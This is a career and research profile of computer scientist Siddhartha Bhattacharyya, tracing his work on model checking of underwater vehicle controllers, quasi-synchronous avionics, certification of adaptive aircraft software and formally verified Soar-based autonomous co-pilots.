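# Siddhartha Bhattacharyya: career and research on verifying autonomous aircraft systems

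## Education, early career and the problem he works on

Siddhartha Bhattacharyya is a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology (Florida Tech). He works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving properties of it, and he applies them to autonomous and learning software, mostly for aircraft. He trained as an electrical engineer, and his first vehicles were submarines. His faculty profile, Florida Institute of Technology's *Siddhartha Bhattacharyya*, dates the main stages of his career:

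| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | BIT Mesra, India | B.E., electrical and electronics engineering |
| 2003 | Iowa State University | Master's, electrical engineering |
| 2005 | University of Kentucky | PhD, electrical engineering |
| 2005–2012 | Kentucky State University | Faculty member, later tenured; interim chair of computer science |
| 2013–2016 | Rockwell Collins | Senior research engineer |
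| Since then | Florida Tech | Associate professor; director of the ASSIST lab |

People often confuse him with another computer scientist of the same name, who studied at Calcutta and Jadavpur.

Bhattacharyya had two doctoral supervisors, Lawrence Holloway at Kentucky and Ratnesh Kumar at Iowa State, and moved between the two universities as a student. Their field was discrete event systems, which jump from one distinct state to another when something happens, as a computer network does when a link fails. His first conference papers, in 2004, were about finding faults in such systems. In most of his later work, he also starts by describing the software as states and events and asking which states it can reach.

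### Model checking

Model checking is an automatic way of answering that question. The engineer supplies a model of the system and a property that should always hold, and a program searches the model's possible behaviours for one that breaks the property.

Suppose an autopilot has three states: Off, Climb and Hold. Engaging it moves it from Off to Climb, reaching the chosen altitude moves it from Climb to Hold, and pressing the disconnect button during Climb moves it back to Off. The property to check is that pressing disconnect always leads to Off. A model checker starts at Off, follows every possible event from every state it reaches, and soon finds a run in which the autopilot engages, climbs, reaches the altitude and enters Hold, then stays in Hold when the pilot presses disconnect. The designer forgot to include a transition from Hold to Off. A tester who tried the button only during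 the climb would have missed the error. A step-by-step failing run like this is called a counterexample, and it is a large part of the method's appeal because it shows the engineer where to look.

Real systems are harder, partly because they have far more states and partly because many also have continuous quantities such as speed and depth. Engineers call a system with both discrete states and continuous quantities a hybrid system. In his doctoral dissertation, *Hierarchical Hybrid-Model Based Design, Verification, Simulation, and Synthesis of Mission Control*, Bhattacharyya (2005) noted that automatic checking works only for the few classes of hybrid system that engineers can reduce to a finite model. The alternative is theorem proving, in which a person builds a mathematical proof with a computer's help. It covers much more but needs an expert and a lot of labour. He chose model checking,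 which limited what he could establish about the vehicle.

### The underwater vehicle

Pennsylvania State University's Applied Research Laboratory had been designing autonomous underwater vehicles for over 50 years, mainly with US Navy support. From 2001 to 2005 the Office of Naval Research funded Kumar and Holloway to work with the laboratory on a mission controller, the software that determines what a vehicle does next. Bhattacharyya was a doctoral student on the project and spent the summer of 2004 at the laboratory.

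Tangirala, O'Connor and colleagues, a team that included Bhattacharyya and both his supervisors, presented the design at the 2005 American Control Conference. It has three layers above the vehicle's own controls:

- Behaviours, at the bottom, are basic skills such as steering to a point or loitering near one.
- Operations are the pieces of a mission that a user would recognise, such as travelling to a waypoint or taking a GPS fix.
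- Coordinators, at the top, put operations in order. One runs them in sequence, one interrupts the sequence when a timed order falls due, and one watches for danger and can abort the mission.

A behaviour is a finite sequence of vehicle controllers. An operation is a sequence that can mix behaviours and vehicle controllers, and a mission is a sequence that can mix operations and vehicle controllers. Tangirala and colleagues kept this structure tidy and accepted restrictions on the controller so that they could verify it. They allowed only clocks and variables with simple dynamics inside the decision logic, and moved all other continuous mathematics into separate functions.

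The layers also keep the search small. Twelve modules with ten states each could combine into a trillion joint states. In *A bottom-up approach to verification of hybrid model-based hierarchical controllers* (2006), O'Connor, Tangirala and colleagues, again including Bhattacharyya, avoided searching all these combinations by verifying the lowest layer first and then each higher layer, assuming that everything beneath it was correct. To check one module, the engineer replaces the modules around it with much simpler stand-ins. A "driver" replaces the modules that command it and only issues the relevant orders, while a "stub" replaces the modules it commands and only sends back replies. The engineer then joins the pieces, queries the model checker, fixes whatever fails and goes on to the next module.

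The model checker was Uppaal, which handles state machines with clocks. The laboratory had built the controller in a different tool, Teja, and its staff wrote a converter between the two. In Teja, a table lists which modules receive each signal. An ordinary Uppaal channel joins exactly one sender to one receiver, so the team switched to broadcast channels. Any listening module can pick up a broadcast, including one that the Teja table leaves out, so someone had to compare the models with the table by eye. A proof about the models applies to the software only as far as the two match, and part of that match depended on this manual check.

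The clearest record of what the checking found is the final report to the Navy, by Holloway and Kumar (2007), in *DEPSCOR*. They list six requirements for every behaviour and operation, including that a module must never deadlock and must obey an abort command whatever state it is in. Their worked example is the GPS-fix module, which stops the propulsion, brings the vehicle to the surface, raises a mast, takes a position fix, lowers the mast and dives again. Using Uppaal, they found that the safety coordinator could be aborting while the GPS-fix module was not idle. The module has a state for reporting that a step has taken too long, and the designers had given that state no response to an abort. This is the same kind of flaw as the autopilot's missing arrow, but in software meant for a real vehicle. For example, if the vehicle starts to surface but fails to get there in time, the module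 enters the reporting state, and an abort that arrives then has no effect.

A further query showed that, on one transition, the module sent an abort instead of reporting that steering was complete. The abort could wrongly stop whatever had ordered the fix. Holloway and Kumar explain how to correct both errors. They also report that the laboratory's researchers, led by Sekhar Tangirala and John Dzielski, put the mission controller on two of their vehicles.

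Bhattacharyya's own dissertation reports more checks, with 148 queries across 12 modules, ranging from 2 for the module that makes the vehicle wait to 34 for the sequential coordinator. He concluded that the checking confirmed the modules' correctness "for progress", meaning that orders lead to completed or properly terminated actions. The total should be read with some caution, because dozens of the queries check whether the model can reach a state in which "if A then B" holds, and in logic that statement is true whenever A is false. One query is meant to show that the launch module can take the vehicle below the surface. It checks for a reachable state in which, if the module is retracting the mast, it is also diving. The module starts out idle, with no mast retraction under way, so the query passes before the vehicle has moved. Queries of this kind can pass on a faulty design. Those in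 the Navy report are much stronger, because they check whether the system can reach a specified bad state. None of the 12 queries that the dissertation lists for the GPS-fix module covers aborts.

Bhattacharyya acknowledged other gaps. He did not check the functions that contain the continuous mathematics, so the results do not cover how the vehicle moves through water. Three timing queries on the waypoint module ran so long that he recorded no answer. He also acknowledged that drivers and stubs can hide faults that appear only when all the real modules run together. Partly for that reason, he wrote a program that turned the Uppaal models into animations of the vehicle carrying out its orders, though he described it as a very basic tool.

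In the last part of his dissertation, Bhattacharyya moved from checking coordinators to generating them. Each coordinator has a fixed skeleton (start up, make contact with the vehicle, wait for orders, end the mission), and for each new type of order the algorithm adds a state and the arrows for starting, finishing, suspending and aborting it. If the construction is right, every coordinator it produces has its abort arrows from the start. He argued for this in a series of short lemmas, but had not implemented the algorithms when he finished in September 2005. He published a paper on the subject with Kumar, Tangirala and Holloway at the OCEANS conference in Vancouver in 2007.

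### Kentucky State University

Bhattacharyya began teaching at Kentucky State as a visiting assistant professor in January 2005, before he finished his doctorate, and became an assistant professor that autumn. He stayed until 2012, gained tenure and served as interim chair of the Division of Computer Science. According to Florida Institute of Technology, he also worked on developing a new programme there.

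In these years he also applied the same methods to other machines. He spent a summer as a faculty fellow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, working on ways to verify the control of a "smart" power grid, which is run partly by software. The biography attached to his later talk, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, dates the fellowship to 2007. A paper with four co-authors, "Power system smart control and verification", appeared in April 2008.

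He then turned to wireless sensor networks, sets of small radio-linked devices that measure their surroundings. As principal investigator on projects funded through the Kentucky Science and Technology Corporation, he used these networks to monitor equipment and diagnose faults, returning to the subject of his student papers. He and J. Green published on real-time logic verification for sensor networks in 2009, and a 2010 paper with four colleagues used vibration readings to classify vehicles. This work was modest and rather scattered compared with his underwater work. None of it concerned aircraft, for which a regulator decides what evidence is sufficient.

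### Certification, and software that changes in use

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that an aircraft or its equipment meets the required safety standards. The main document for software is DO-178C, an industry standard that a joint US and European committee began work on in 2005 to replace DO-178B, which dates from 1992. Cofer (2012) explained the standard in a talk, *DO-178C*, a year before Bhattacharyya joined him at Rockwell Collins. Regulators certify the aircraft rather than its software, and they accept DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that the software meets their requirements.

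The standard sorts software by the harm a failure could do, from level A, where the result would be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Software at higher levels has to meet more objectives. The developer starts from requirements for the whole system and works down through software requirements, design and source code to the code that runs on the processor. At each step the developer has to show, through review, analysis and testing, that the lower description complies with the one above it and that every item traces back to a requirement. Cofer described the aim as software that implements its requirements "and nothing else".

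Under DO-178B, formal methods counted as an "alternate method". DO-178C came with a supplement that sets out how a developer can use them for certification credit, in some cases in place of tests. Cofer gave an example from industry, the software that manages the windows on a cockpit display, where model checking of 563 properties found 98 errors. One component alone had about 10^37 possible states, far more than testing could cover. The supplement requires that the method never report a property as true when it might be false, and that the developer state and justify every assumption. The drivers and stubs of the underwater project are such assumptions, and a certification authority would have wanted a justification for each one.

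All of this assumes that the software in service is the software that the developer checked. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour while in use, in response to its surroundings or to damage. Engineers want such systems because, for example, a flight controller that retunes itself after losing part of a control surface might save an aircraft that a fixed controller would lose. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), noted that industry already used adaptive systems in plant control and missile guidance, but civil aviation did not.

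They traced the difficulty to one assumption behind safety assurance, that people can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. If the three-state autopilot could change the arrows in its own diagram during flight, the engineer might have added the missing arrow and the model checker might have found no errors, but that result would apply only to the old diagram. Testing has the same problem, because the tests covered the settings the controller had on the ground, not the ones it reached in flight.

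It may still be possible to certify adaptive software. The rule a controller uses to adapt is usually ordinary fixed code, which engineers can review and trace like any other code. The open question is what that rule might produce. Wilkinson and colleagues went through the DO-178C objectives one at a time for a single example controller. They judged it extremely difficult to determine whether the existing process suits adaptive systems in general, but possible to determine this for a specific system. They also proposed extra objectives for the system as a whole, because they thought developers had to deal with adaptation well before anyone wrote code. By then, Bhattacharyya had worked on the same problem at Rockwell Collins, in a 2015 report for NASA.

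## Rockwell Collins, 2013 to 2016

Bhattacharyya was a senior research engineer at the Advanced Technology Center, the research arm of Rockwell Collins, from 2013 to 2016. The company, based in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, made cockpit displays, flight controls and radios for airlines and the military.

The centre had a formal methods group before Bhattacharyya came. According to Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models* (2012), Darren Cofer, Steven Miller and Andrew Gacek were working on modelling, analysis and tools for META, a programme to find new ways of designing and verifying defence systems. Of Bhattacharyya's two best-documented projects at the company, one was with Miller and the other with Cofer. Brian Wolford, an engineer at the centre with the same job title as Bhattacharyya, worked on unmanned aircraft and machine learning, according to Zazulia's profile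 of him, *The Unmanned Future at Rockwell Collins’ Advanced Technology Center* (2018).

According to Florida Institute of Technology, Bhattacharyya was a principal investigator and researcher on programmes for NASA, the defence research agency DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and the Office of Naval Research. He also worked on model-based engineering with Honeywell, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The biography for his later talk on intelligent agents names four projects. Two, one for AFRL and one for NASA, led to published work.

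For the other two projects, only the names are public, not what Bhattacharyya did on them. Loyal Wingman is the US Air Force's term for an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one and supports its pilot. The DARPA programme, on "system of systems" integration, looked at spreading the functions of one combat aircraft over many linked ones. For the Office of Naval Research, no project name from these years is public.

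### Computers that do not share a clock

Many aircraft functions run on two or more computers so that they keep working if one computer fails. Each computer repeats a short cycle in which it reads its inputs, computes and writes its outputs. The clocks driving these cycles are set to the same rate, or multiples of it, but are not synchronized. One clock may run slightly fast (drift), and single ticks may come a little early or late (jitter). Engineers call such a system quasi-synchronous.

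Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2014) used a common avionics example, the Pilot Flying System, in *Verification of quasi-synchronous systems with Uppaal*. At any moment, one of an airliner's two pilots is the "pilot flying", who is in charge of the primary flight controls. Pressing a transfer button switches the role to the other side of the cockpit, and the computers on the two sides have to agree on which pilot has it.

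This is easy to design badly. For example, each computer might read the button every 200 milliseconds and change its own record whenever it finds the button newly pressed. If the two computers read the button at the same times, both would detect a press or both would miss it, so exactly one side would always have the role. But the left computer might read it at 0, 200 and 400 milliseconds and the right one at 120, 320 and 520. If the left side has the role and the pilot presses the button at 150 and releases it at 250, the left computer detects the press at 200 and gives up the role. The right computer misses the press between its readings at 120 and 320, so it never takes the role, and neither pilot is recorded as flying.

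A ground test could easily miss this, because the design works when the clocks are in step. If one clock runs fast by one part in 10,000, the gap between them takes about 33 minutes to pass through every possible value, so a short test covers only a few of those values.

A model checker can try every possible order of events, but there may be a great many. Two computers that tick ten times each in step produce only one order, but if their ticks never coincide and can otherwise fall in any order, there are 184,756. Quasi-synchronous clocks allow fewer than that, because two clocks with the same rate cannot get far ahead of each other. A common simplification is to assume that neither computer ticks more than twice in a row, which leaves 8,196 orders in this example. Miller had been working on the problem for years. In 2005, he, Whalen and colleagues noted in *A Methodology for the Design and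 Verification of Globally Asynchronous/Locally Synchronous Architectures* that model checking was by then practical for many complex systems with a single clock, but that many real systems join several components that each have their own.

The 2014 project tried to make such checks available to engineers who were not specialists in them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues came from Rockwell Collins, Stony Brook University and the University of Iowa, and they built a chain of translators:

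1. The engineer describes the system's architecture and synchronization logic in a subset of SysML, a widely used graphical notation for systems engineering.
2. A translator turns this description into AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language), a standard language for describing the components and connections of embedded systems.
3. Two more translators turn the AADL model into input for two model checkers, Uppaal and Kind.

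An AADL model of the Pilot Flying System would contain, for example, the two computers, the data links between them, the program each computer runs and how often that program runs. These details matter in the button example.

Bhattacharyya knew Uppaal from the underwater project. *A Tutorial on Uppaal* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2004) describes it as a toolbox for verifying real-time systems, developed jointly by Uppsala and Aalborg universities. Its models are state machines with clocks, called timed automata. An arrow can have a condition on a clock and can reset the clock to zero, and a state can have a limit on how long the system may stay there. For example, a computer with a 200-millisecond cycle and 5 milliseconds of jitter needs one clock, x, and one state, with an arrow leading from the state back to itself. The system can take the arrow once x reaches 195 and must take it before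 x exceeds 205. Each time it does, the program runs once and x resets to zero. A clock can take infinitely many values, but Uppaal groups together those that make no difference to any condition, so the search is finite.

Kind comes from Cesare Tinelli's group at Iowa and works on Lustre, a language for synchronous systems, in which everything happens on a shared tick. It therefore approaches a quasi-synchronous system by starting with a common clock, while Uppaal starts with independent clocks. Bourke (2018), in *Quasi-synchrony*, calls Lustre ideal for programming an important class of embedded controllers.

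Uppaal's clocks suited the problem, but the translation was awkward. Bhattacharyya (2014) listed the difficulties in a conference talk with the same title as the paper. The main one was that Uppaal has only one construct, the process, for both dividing a model into parts and letting those parts run independently. In a quasi-synchronous system, the parts of the program inside one computer run in lockstep, and only the computers are out of step with each other. If each part becomes a Uppaal process, the parts inside one computer can also fall out of step, which does not happen in the real system, so the team had to add constraints to keep them in lockstep.

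Another difficulty was that many safety properties compare a value with its previous value, but Uppaal had no operator for referring to the previous or next step. For example, "pressing the button transfers the role" means that if the left side had the role before the press, the right side has it afterwards. The usual workaround is to store the old value in an extra variable, but each one can make the search larger. Bhattacharyya also concluded that verifying a synchronous system is considerably faster and easier than verifying a quasi-synchronous one, which is a good reason to keep as much of a design as possible on one clock.

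The team finished its final report for AFRL in July 2015, with Miller as first author. The 2014 paper shows a way to get from an engineer's drawing to a model checker. As in the underwater project, the method's value depends on how accurate the translators are. The drawing goes through two translations before Uppaal checks the result. Sending the same AADL model to two model checkers gives some protection, since a disagreement between their results would point to a faulty translator. But a mistake in the first translation, from SysML to AADL, would reach both tools and could go unnoticed.

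### Certifying software that adapts

Bhattacharyya also led a study for NASA's Langley Research Center of software that, unlike the Pilot Flying System, changes while in use. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues surveyed intelligent and adaptive algorithms for civil aviation, sorted them by approach and identified the gaps and challenges in certifying each approach. They expected the next generation of aircraft to use adaptive control in adverse conditions, and unmanned aircraft to carry software that makes the high-level decisions pilots normally make. They saw serious barriers to both, and traced them to the assumption Wilkinson's team had identified, that a system is completely verified before use.

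Bhattacharyya oversaw the work, drew up the outline and characterized the algorithms. Cofer, who had explained DO-178C in 2012, wrote about the certification challenges. The Aerospace Control and Guidance Systems Committee's *Meeting No. 115 General Meeting Agenda* (2015) lists him as presenting the study to control specialists in Portland, Oregon, on 6 March 2015.

Knowledge of intelligent and adaptive control came from David Musliner, Joseph Mueller and Eric Engstrom of Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), a research company in Minneapolis. Musliner's work combines building autonomous systems with verifying them. He later worked with Edmund Clarke, a co-inventor of model checking, on Goldman, Bryce and colleagues' *HyCIRCA* (2018), a report for AFRL on generating and verifying autonomous systems that control physical machines.

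"Adaptive" covers methods that pose very different problems for a regulator. The least adaptive is gain scheduling. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. Engineers work out suitable gains on the ground for many combinations of speed and altitude, and in flight the controller looks them up in a table. The table never changes, so engineers can test every entry. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, counted this as partly adaptive control. Truly adaptive systems use learning algorithms or build a model of the aircraft in flight, and he blamed the certification process for their absence from commercial use.

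A textbook rule for a truly adaptive controller is:

dθ/dt = −γ · e · y

Here θ is the gain, y is the response the designer wants, e is the actual response minus y, and γ is a constant that sets how fast the controller adapts. If the aircraft responds too strongly to a command, e and y have the same sign and the gain falls. The rule is fixed and takes about one line of code, but the value of θ at any moment is its starting value plus all the corrections since then, so it depends on the whole flight so far. If γ is too large, the corrections may overshoot and the aircraft may become unstable.

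Other groups were studying the same barrier. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) lists decision making by adaptive systems among the technical obstacles to greater autonomy in aviation. An earlier study, *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, traces the difficulty to requirements-based testing under DO-178C, which is based on the assumption that the software does not adapt. It also suggests additional ways to meet the problematic objectives, as Wilkinson's team later did for the FAA.

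At a conference on unmanned aircraft in Denver in June 2015, Bhattacharyya and his four co-authors offered strategies that "may make it possible" to overcome the challenges. Their paper was also called *Certification considerations for adaptive systems*. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, had examined one remedy, Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*. In this design, an untrusted adaptive controller flies the aircraft inside an envelope that a certified controller protects. A monitor tracks the value of a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to show that a system stays stable. If the value reaches a set limit, the certified controller takes over. Rushby thought engineers more or less knew how to certify such an arrangement.

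The Simplex design works worst when the aircraft is damaged, which is when adaptive control would help most. The limit suits an intact aircraft, so the pilot or an automatic switch has to remove it before the adaptive controller can deal with the damage. Rushby thought an automatic switch would be impossible to certify and expected that pilots would never use a manual one.

As of 2026, aviation standards for machine learning still concentrated on the easier case of models that engineers train and then freeze before they enter service. SAE and EUROCAE, the industry's standards bodies in the US and Europe, began joint work on a process standard for machine learning in 2019. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" ones, which keep changing. Engineers also now use AI to write software. Collins Aerospace (2026), the successor to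 Rockwell Collins, warned that people find code from language models difficult to inspect, evaluate and maintain, all of which certification requires. Its engineers proposed having the models produce material that formal verification, inspection and testing can check.

### A "pilot's license" for autonomy

Regulators assess human pilots through flight experience, tests and periodic reviews, rather than by tracing their decisions back to written requirements as they do with software. In the United States, a student pilot normally needs at least 40 hours of flight time for a private licence, and must pass a knowledge test and a flight test with an examiner. Further ratings allow the pilot to fly in cloud or to command particular large aircraft. Pilots normally need a review with an instructor every two years to keep flying as pilot in command.

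Bhattacharyya and three colleagues applied this comparison to software. Florida Institute of Technology lists an October 2016 patent by Bhattacharyya, J. Davis, T. Vogl and A. Mclean, titled "Verifiable autonomy: A step towards pilot's license for autonomy". Patent Leaderboard's page *Angus L. McLean* lists a patent by the same four people, US 9,529,362, but dates it 27 December 2016 and titles it "Autonomous aircraft operating system, device, and method". These are probably the same patent, since all four names match. An examiner accepted the invention as new, but that isn't evidence that a regulator would license the software.

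The group combined formal methods with the study of human thinking. Jennifer Davis, a mathematician at the Advanced Technology Center, had verified the mission behaviour of unmanned aircraft and completed the proofs for a theorem-proving case study on DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. In May 2015 the four inventors and two colleagues, M. Matessa and L. Smith-Velazquez, presented "Enhancing autonomy with trusted cognitive modeling" at an unmanned vehicles conference in Atlanta. A cognitive model is a program that imitates how people reason and remember. Matessa had co-written a 1997 paper on ACT-R, one of the best-known cognitive models.

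A licence could cover software whose decisions nobody can trace to a requirement, and a regulator could extend the software's privileges in steps, as with pilot ratings. The objection is that a flying test works partly because examiners know how people fail. A student who copes with a crosswind on one runway will probably cope on the next, but software can pass many tests and then fail in a situation a person would find easy. Every aircraft with the same version would share the fault. An adaptive program might also change after the test.

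A poster for Bhattacharyya's talk on intelligent agents, with Davis among its authors, outlines a way around this last problem. Engineers convert existing checklists into a form that a software agent can search, and the agent learns the best path through them offline. The new rules are then formally verified before the agent uses them in operation. The other two authors, Thomas Eskridge and Marco Carvalho, were at Florida Tech, where Bhattacharyya was also working by then.

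## The move to Florida Tech and the verified co-pilot

Bhattacharyya took his research with him when he moved to Florida Tech. He had moved by 29 January 2016, when CPS-VO, an online archive for research on computer-controlled physical systems, posted the checklist poster. Florida Tech and Rockwell Collins were working together before he moved. In 2015 he wrote a joint report on verifiable autonomy with Eskridge, Carvalho and Vogl, a co-inventor on the "pilot's license" patent.

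### Translating Soar into Uppaal

The agents on the poster ran in Soar, a cognitive architecture, or general framework for building rule-based agents. A Soar agent keeps facts about its situation in a working memory, and each of its rules has a condition and an action. In every cycle, the rules whose conditions hold propose "operators", or possible next steps. Soar selects one, and further rules carry it out. The agent can learn by "chunking", which merges several rules into one, or by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to change how strongly it prefers one operator to another.

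Such agents adapt well, but Bhattacharyya and his co-authors pointed out that the usual design methods cannot detect conflicts between rules, either at design time or after the agent has adapted. They therefore translated the rules into Uppaal to check that the checklist agent starts within a set number of steps, checks every item and finishes within a set range of steps. They found the translation hard partly because Soar attaches values to some variables only while it runs, and partly because Uppaal still had no operator for a variable's previous value, a limitation that had already caused trouble with the Pilot Flying System.

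By 2018 the group had automated the translation for part of the Soar language. Bhattacharyya, Eskridge, Carvalho, M. Stafford and Natasha Neogi of NASA's Langley Research Center presented it at that year's NASA Formal Methods Symposium. Their example was an automated co-pilot that handles an engine failure during an airliner's takeoff. Before takeoff, the crew calculates V1, the speed up to which the aircraft can still stop on the runway. Beyond V1, the crew should take off and deal with the failure in the air. The agent monitors the instruments, makes the co-pilot's spoken callouts and responds if an engine fails between 80 knots and V1, when the crew has to abandon the takeoff.

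Fifteen Soar rules described this behaviour. The translator turned each rule into a small timed automaton with two states, Start and Run, and a transition between them that is possible only when the rule's condition holds. A separate scheduler broadcasts a signal that makes an enabled rule fire, then checks whether the agent has reached its goal and, if not, broadcasts again.

The team also flew the agent in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, but Uppaal found an error that those flights had not shown. In Soar, something is supposed to change in every cycle, so the designers had given the agent a counter, with no upper limit, that increased while the agent waited for new data. In the simulator, some event always came before the number grew too large. Uppaal also explored runs in which nothing happened for a long time, and it reported that the counter went out of range. A co-pilot with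 this fault could in effect time out during a long period without events.

The translator handled only two of Soar's twelve kinds of preference, and it did not support arithmetic in a rule's actions or rules that change through learning. Neogi, Bhattacharyya and three others later proved the translation correct and applied it to learned rules, whatever learning mechanism had produced them. This partly addresses the problem of adaptive software, but only if someone repeats the check whenever the agent learns a new rule.

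### A co-pilot for city flights

From February 2020 to December 2023, NASA Langley funded a larger project on the same idea, Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (AHMIIAS). An increasingly autonomous system takes over more functions from people than today's systems do, but is not fully autonomous. Davis, who led the project at Collins Aerospace, gives its three aims in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*: to specify what the pilot and the autonomous co-pilot each do, to verify that the two together satisfy safety properties, and to verify that the co-pilot meets its own requirements.

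The project focused on urban air mobility, or short passenger flights over cities. Its main account, *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021), works through two emergencies in an AW609, a tiltrotor that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. The team chose them so that the software would detect the problem first in one and the pilot would in the other. In the first, tall buildings make GPS unreliable. The co-pilot detects that the GPS position differs from those given by Lidar (a laser sensor) and the inertial measurement unit, which tracks the aircraft's motion. It warns the pilot, who accepts or rejects the warning. In the second, a damaged vehicle is blocking the landing pad. The pilot notices it and aborts the landing, and the co-pilot works out other landing sites and recommends one, with its reasons.

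The work had four phases:

1. In the requirements phase, the team used the scenarios to decide who does what.
2. In the design and analysis phase, they built a formal model of the pilot, the co-pilot and the sensors, and proved safety properties of it.
3. In the implementation phase, they wrote the co-pilot in Soar and connected it to X-Plane.
4. In the testing and verification phase, they ran the scenarios in the simulator, then translated the co-pilot for a model checker.

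Many of the requirements came from crew resource management, the training that teaches airline crews to work together. Michael Matessa, who had worked with Bhattacharyya and Davis on cognitive modelling in 2015, had already studied how to apply this training to teams of people and machines. The team adopted two rules from it. A crew member who passes on information waits for an acknowledgement, and the pilot in command listens to everyone but has the final authority.

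### Contracts for the pilot and the co-pilot

The team wrote the design model in AADL and added contracts with the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment (AGREE). Each contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must then guarantee about its outputs. AGREE checks whether the components' contracts together imply a property of the whole system, without examining their code.

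Unusually, the pilot is one of the components. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledged that they could not really place requirements on a person, and treated the pilot's contract as a description of expected behaviour. The cockpit display can enforce some of that behaviour, for example by greying out the abort button when the aircraft is not landing. The main guarantee is that if the co-pilot reports a sensor as unreliable, the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" at the next step.

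Two parts of the co-pilot's contract matter most here:

- A sensor counts as reliable if its position is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. What counts as close enough depends on the height above the ground.
- The active sensor, the one in use, stays the same unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable sensor is available.

The team proved nine properties of the pilot and co-pilot together. Three of them state that GPS, Lidar or the IMU can never be the only reliable sensor. These follow directly from the definition of reliable, because if GPS is close to Lidar, then Lidar is close to GPS. But under this definition, two sensors that drift to the same wrong position would both count as reliable, and a correct third sensor would not.

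Another property allows the active sensor to be unreliable only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. The contracts guarantee this property. Suppose GPS is active and unreliable now, and one step ago it was already unreliable while Lidar was reliable. The co-pilot must have reported the fault, so the pilot must now answer. The property allows GPS to stay active if the pilot disagrees, and the co-pilot switches away from GPS if the pilot agrees. The argument depends on the pilot answering, which a real pilot may not do.

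### From Soar to nuXmv

AGREE's result depends on the co-pilot meeting its contract. To check the Soar agent itself, the team wrote a second translator, into nuXmv, a model checker for finite- and infinite-state systems.

The paper's example is the takeoff rule. In Soar, the rule proposes the operator "takeoff" if the current task is takeoff, the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. The translator first lists all the variables and writes out Soar's abbreviations in full. It also has to work out whether each variable is an integer, a real number or a name, because Soar does not declare types. The rule's condition then becomes one line of a case statement. With shortened names, the result is roughly:

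```
next(operator) = case
  phase = run & task = takeoff & mode = vertical & throttle < 0.9 : takeoff;
  TRUE : operator;
```

The first line sets the next operator to "takeoff" if the condition holds. The last line keeps the current operator if no condition holds. Like the Uppaal version, the model alternates between a Start phase, which selects a rule, and a Run phase, which applies it.

nuXmv also needs to know how the aircraft behaves. Without that information, it produced a run in which the altitude stayed at zero at full throttle. The team therefore added an input template based on X-Plane data, which linked throttle to altitude and set the thresholds for sensor errors. Another run without the template had the sensors go wrong and recover before the co-pilot had diagnosed the fault. That could easily happen as an aircraft flies out from between tall buildings, so a template that excludes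 it may be hiding a real case.

The team ran 24 queries on the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. The longest query took 67 steps in the first scenario and 140 in the second. The queries vary a lot in strength. One demanding query requires that whenever the GPS error exceeds the limit, the co-pilot later marks the sensor as unreliable. A weaker pattern requires only that an if-then statement hold at some moment in each run. One query of this kind states that if a counter is at five or less, the co-pilot is using Lidar. If the co-pilot is late and the counter reaches six, the condition is false and the query passes. Some queries in Bhattacharyya's dissertation had a similar flaw. The team lists other patterns but does not say how many queries use each one.

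The modelling, simulation and checking together exposed nine errors:

| Where the error was | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Co-pilot's design | It had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", which other software was handling |
| Co-pilot's design | The throttle rules covered values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle went past 1.0 |
| Co-pilot's design | It missed the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
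| Co-pilot's design | It did not reset the abort signal after dealing with it |
| Co-pilot's design | It did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending a switch |
| Translation | The translator included an internal Soar marker that the model did not need |
| Translation | The translator declared some real-number variables as integers |
| Co-pilot's requirements | Misplaced parentheses affected the choice of recommended sensor |
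| Pilot's "requirements" | The pilot's choice of landing option came one step too late |

The integer error is the most worrying for anyone relying on the method. An incorrect type declaration made nuXmv report properties as proved when they should have failed, and the formal methods supplement to DO-178C rules out any method that can do this. The team noticed because the proofs succeeded immediately, but a subtler mistake in the translator might have gone unnoticed.

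The missing reliability check points to a wider mismatch between the Soar agent and the AADL model, which the researchers had designed in parallel. In the model, the co-pilot keeps track of a recommended sensor, but the agent had no equivalent. AGREE properties can also refer directly to earlier values, which is awkward in nuXmv. The researchers therefore proved the nearest equivalent of each requirement, which was not always the same requirement. This leaves a gap because AGREE's proof about the team applies only to a co-pilot that meets the exact contract. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed building future agents from the architecture model and keeping the two consistent.

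### A co-pilot that learns

The next version learned when a particular pilot wants to hear about a sensor error. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, divided errors into four ranges. The co-pilot never gives an alert in the normal range and always gives one in the safety range, where errors are largest. In the two ranges between them, level 1 and level 2, it learns the pilot's preference for each sensor. It receives a reward when the pilot accepts an alert, which makes it more likely to give that alert again, and a penalty when the pilot rejects one. Coloured bars on the display show the pilot what the co-pilot has learned.

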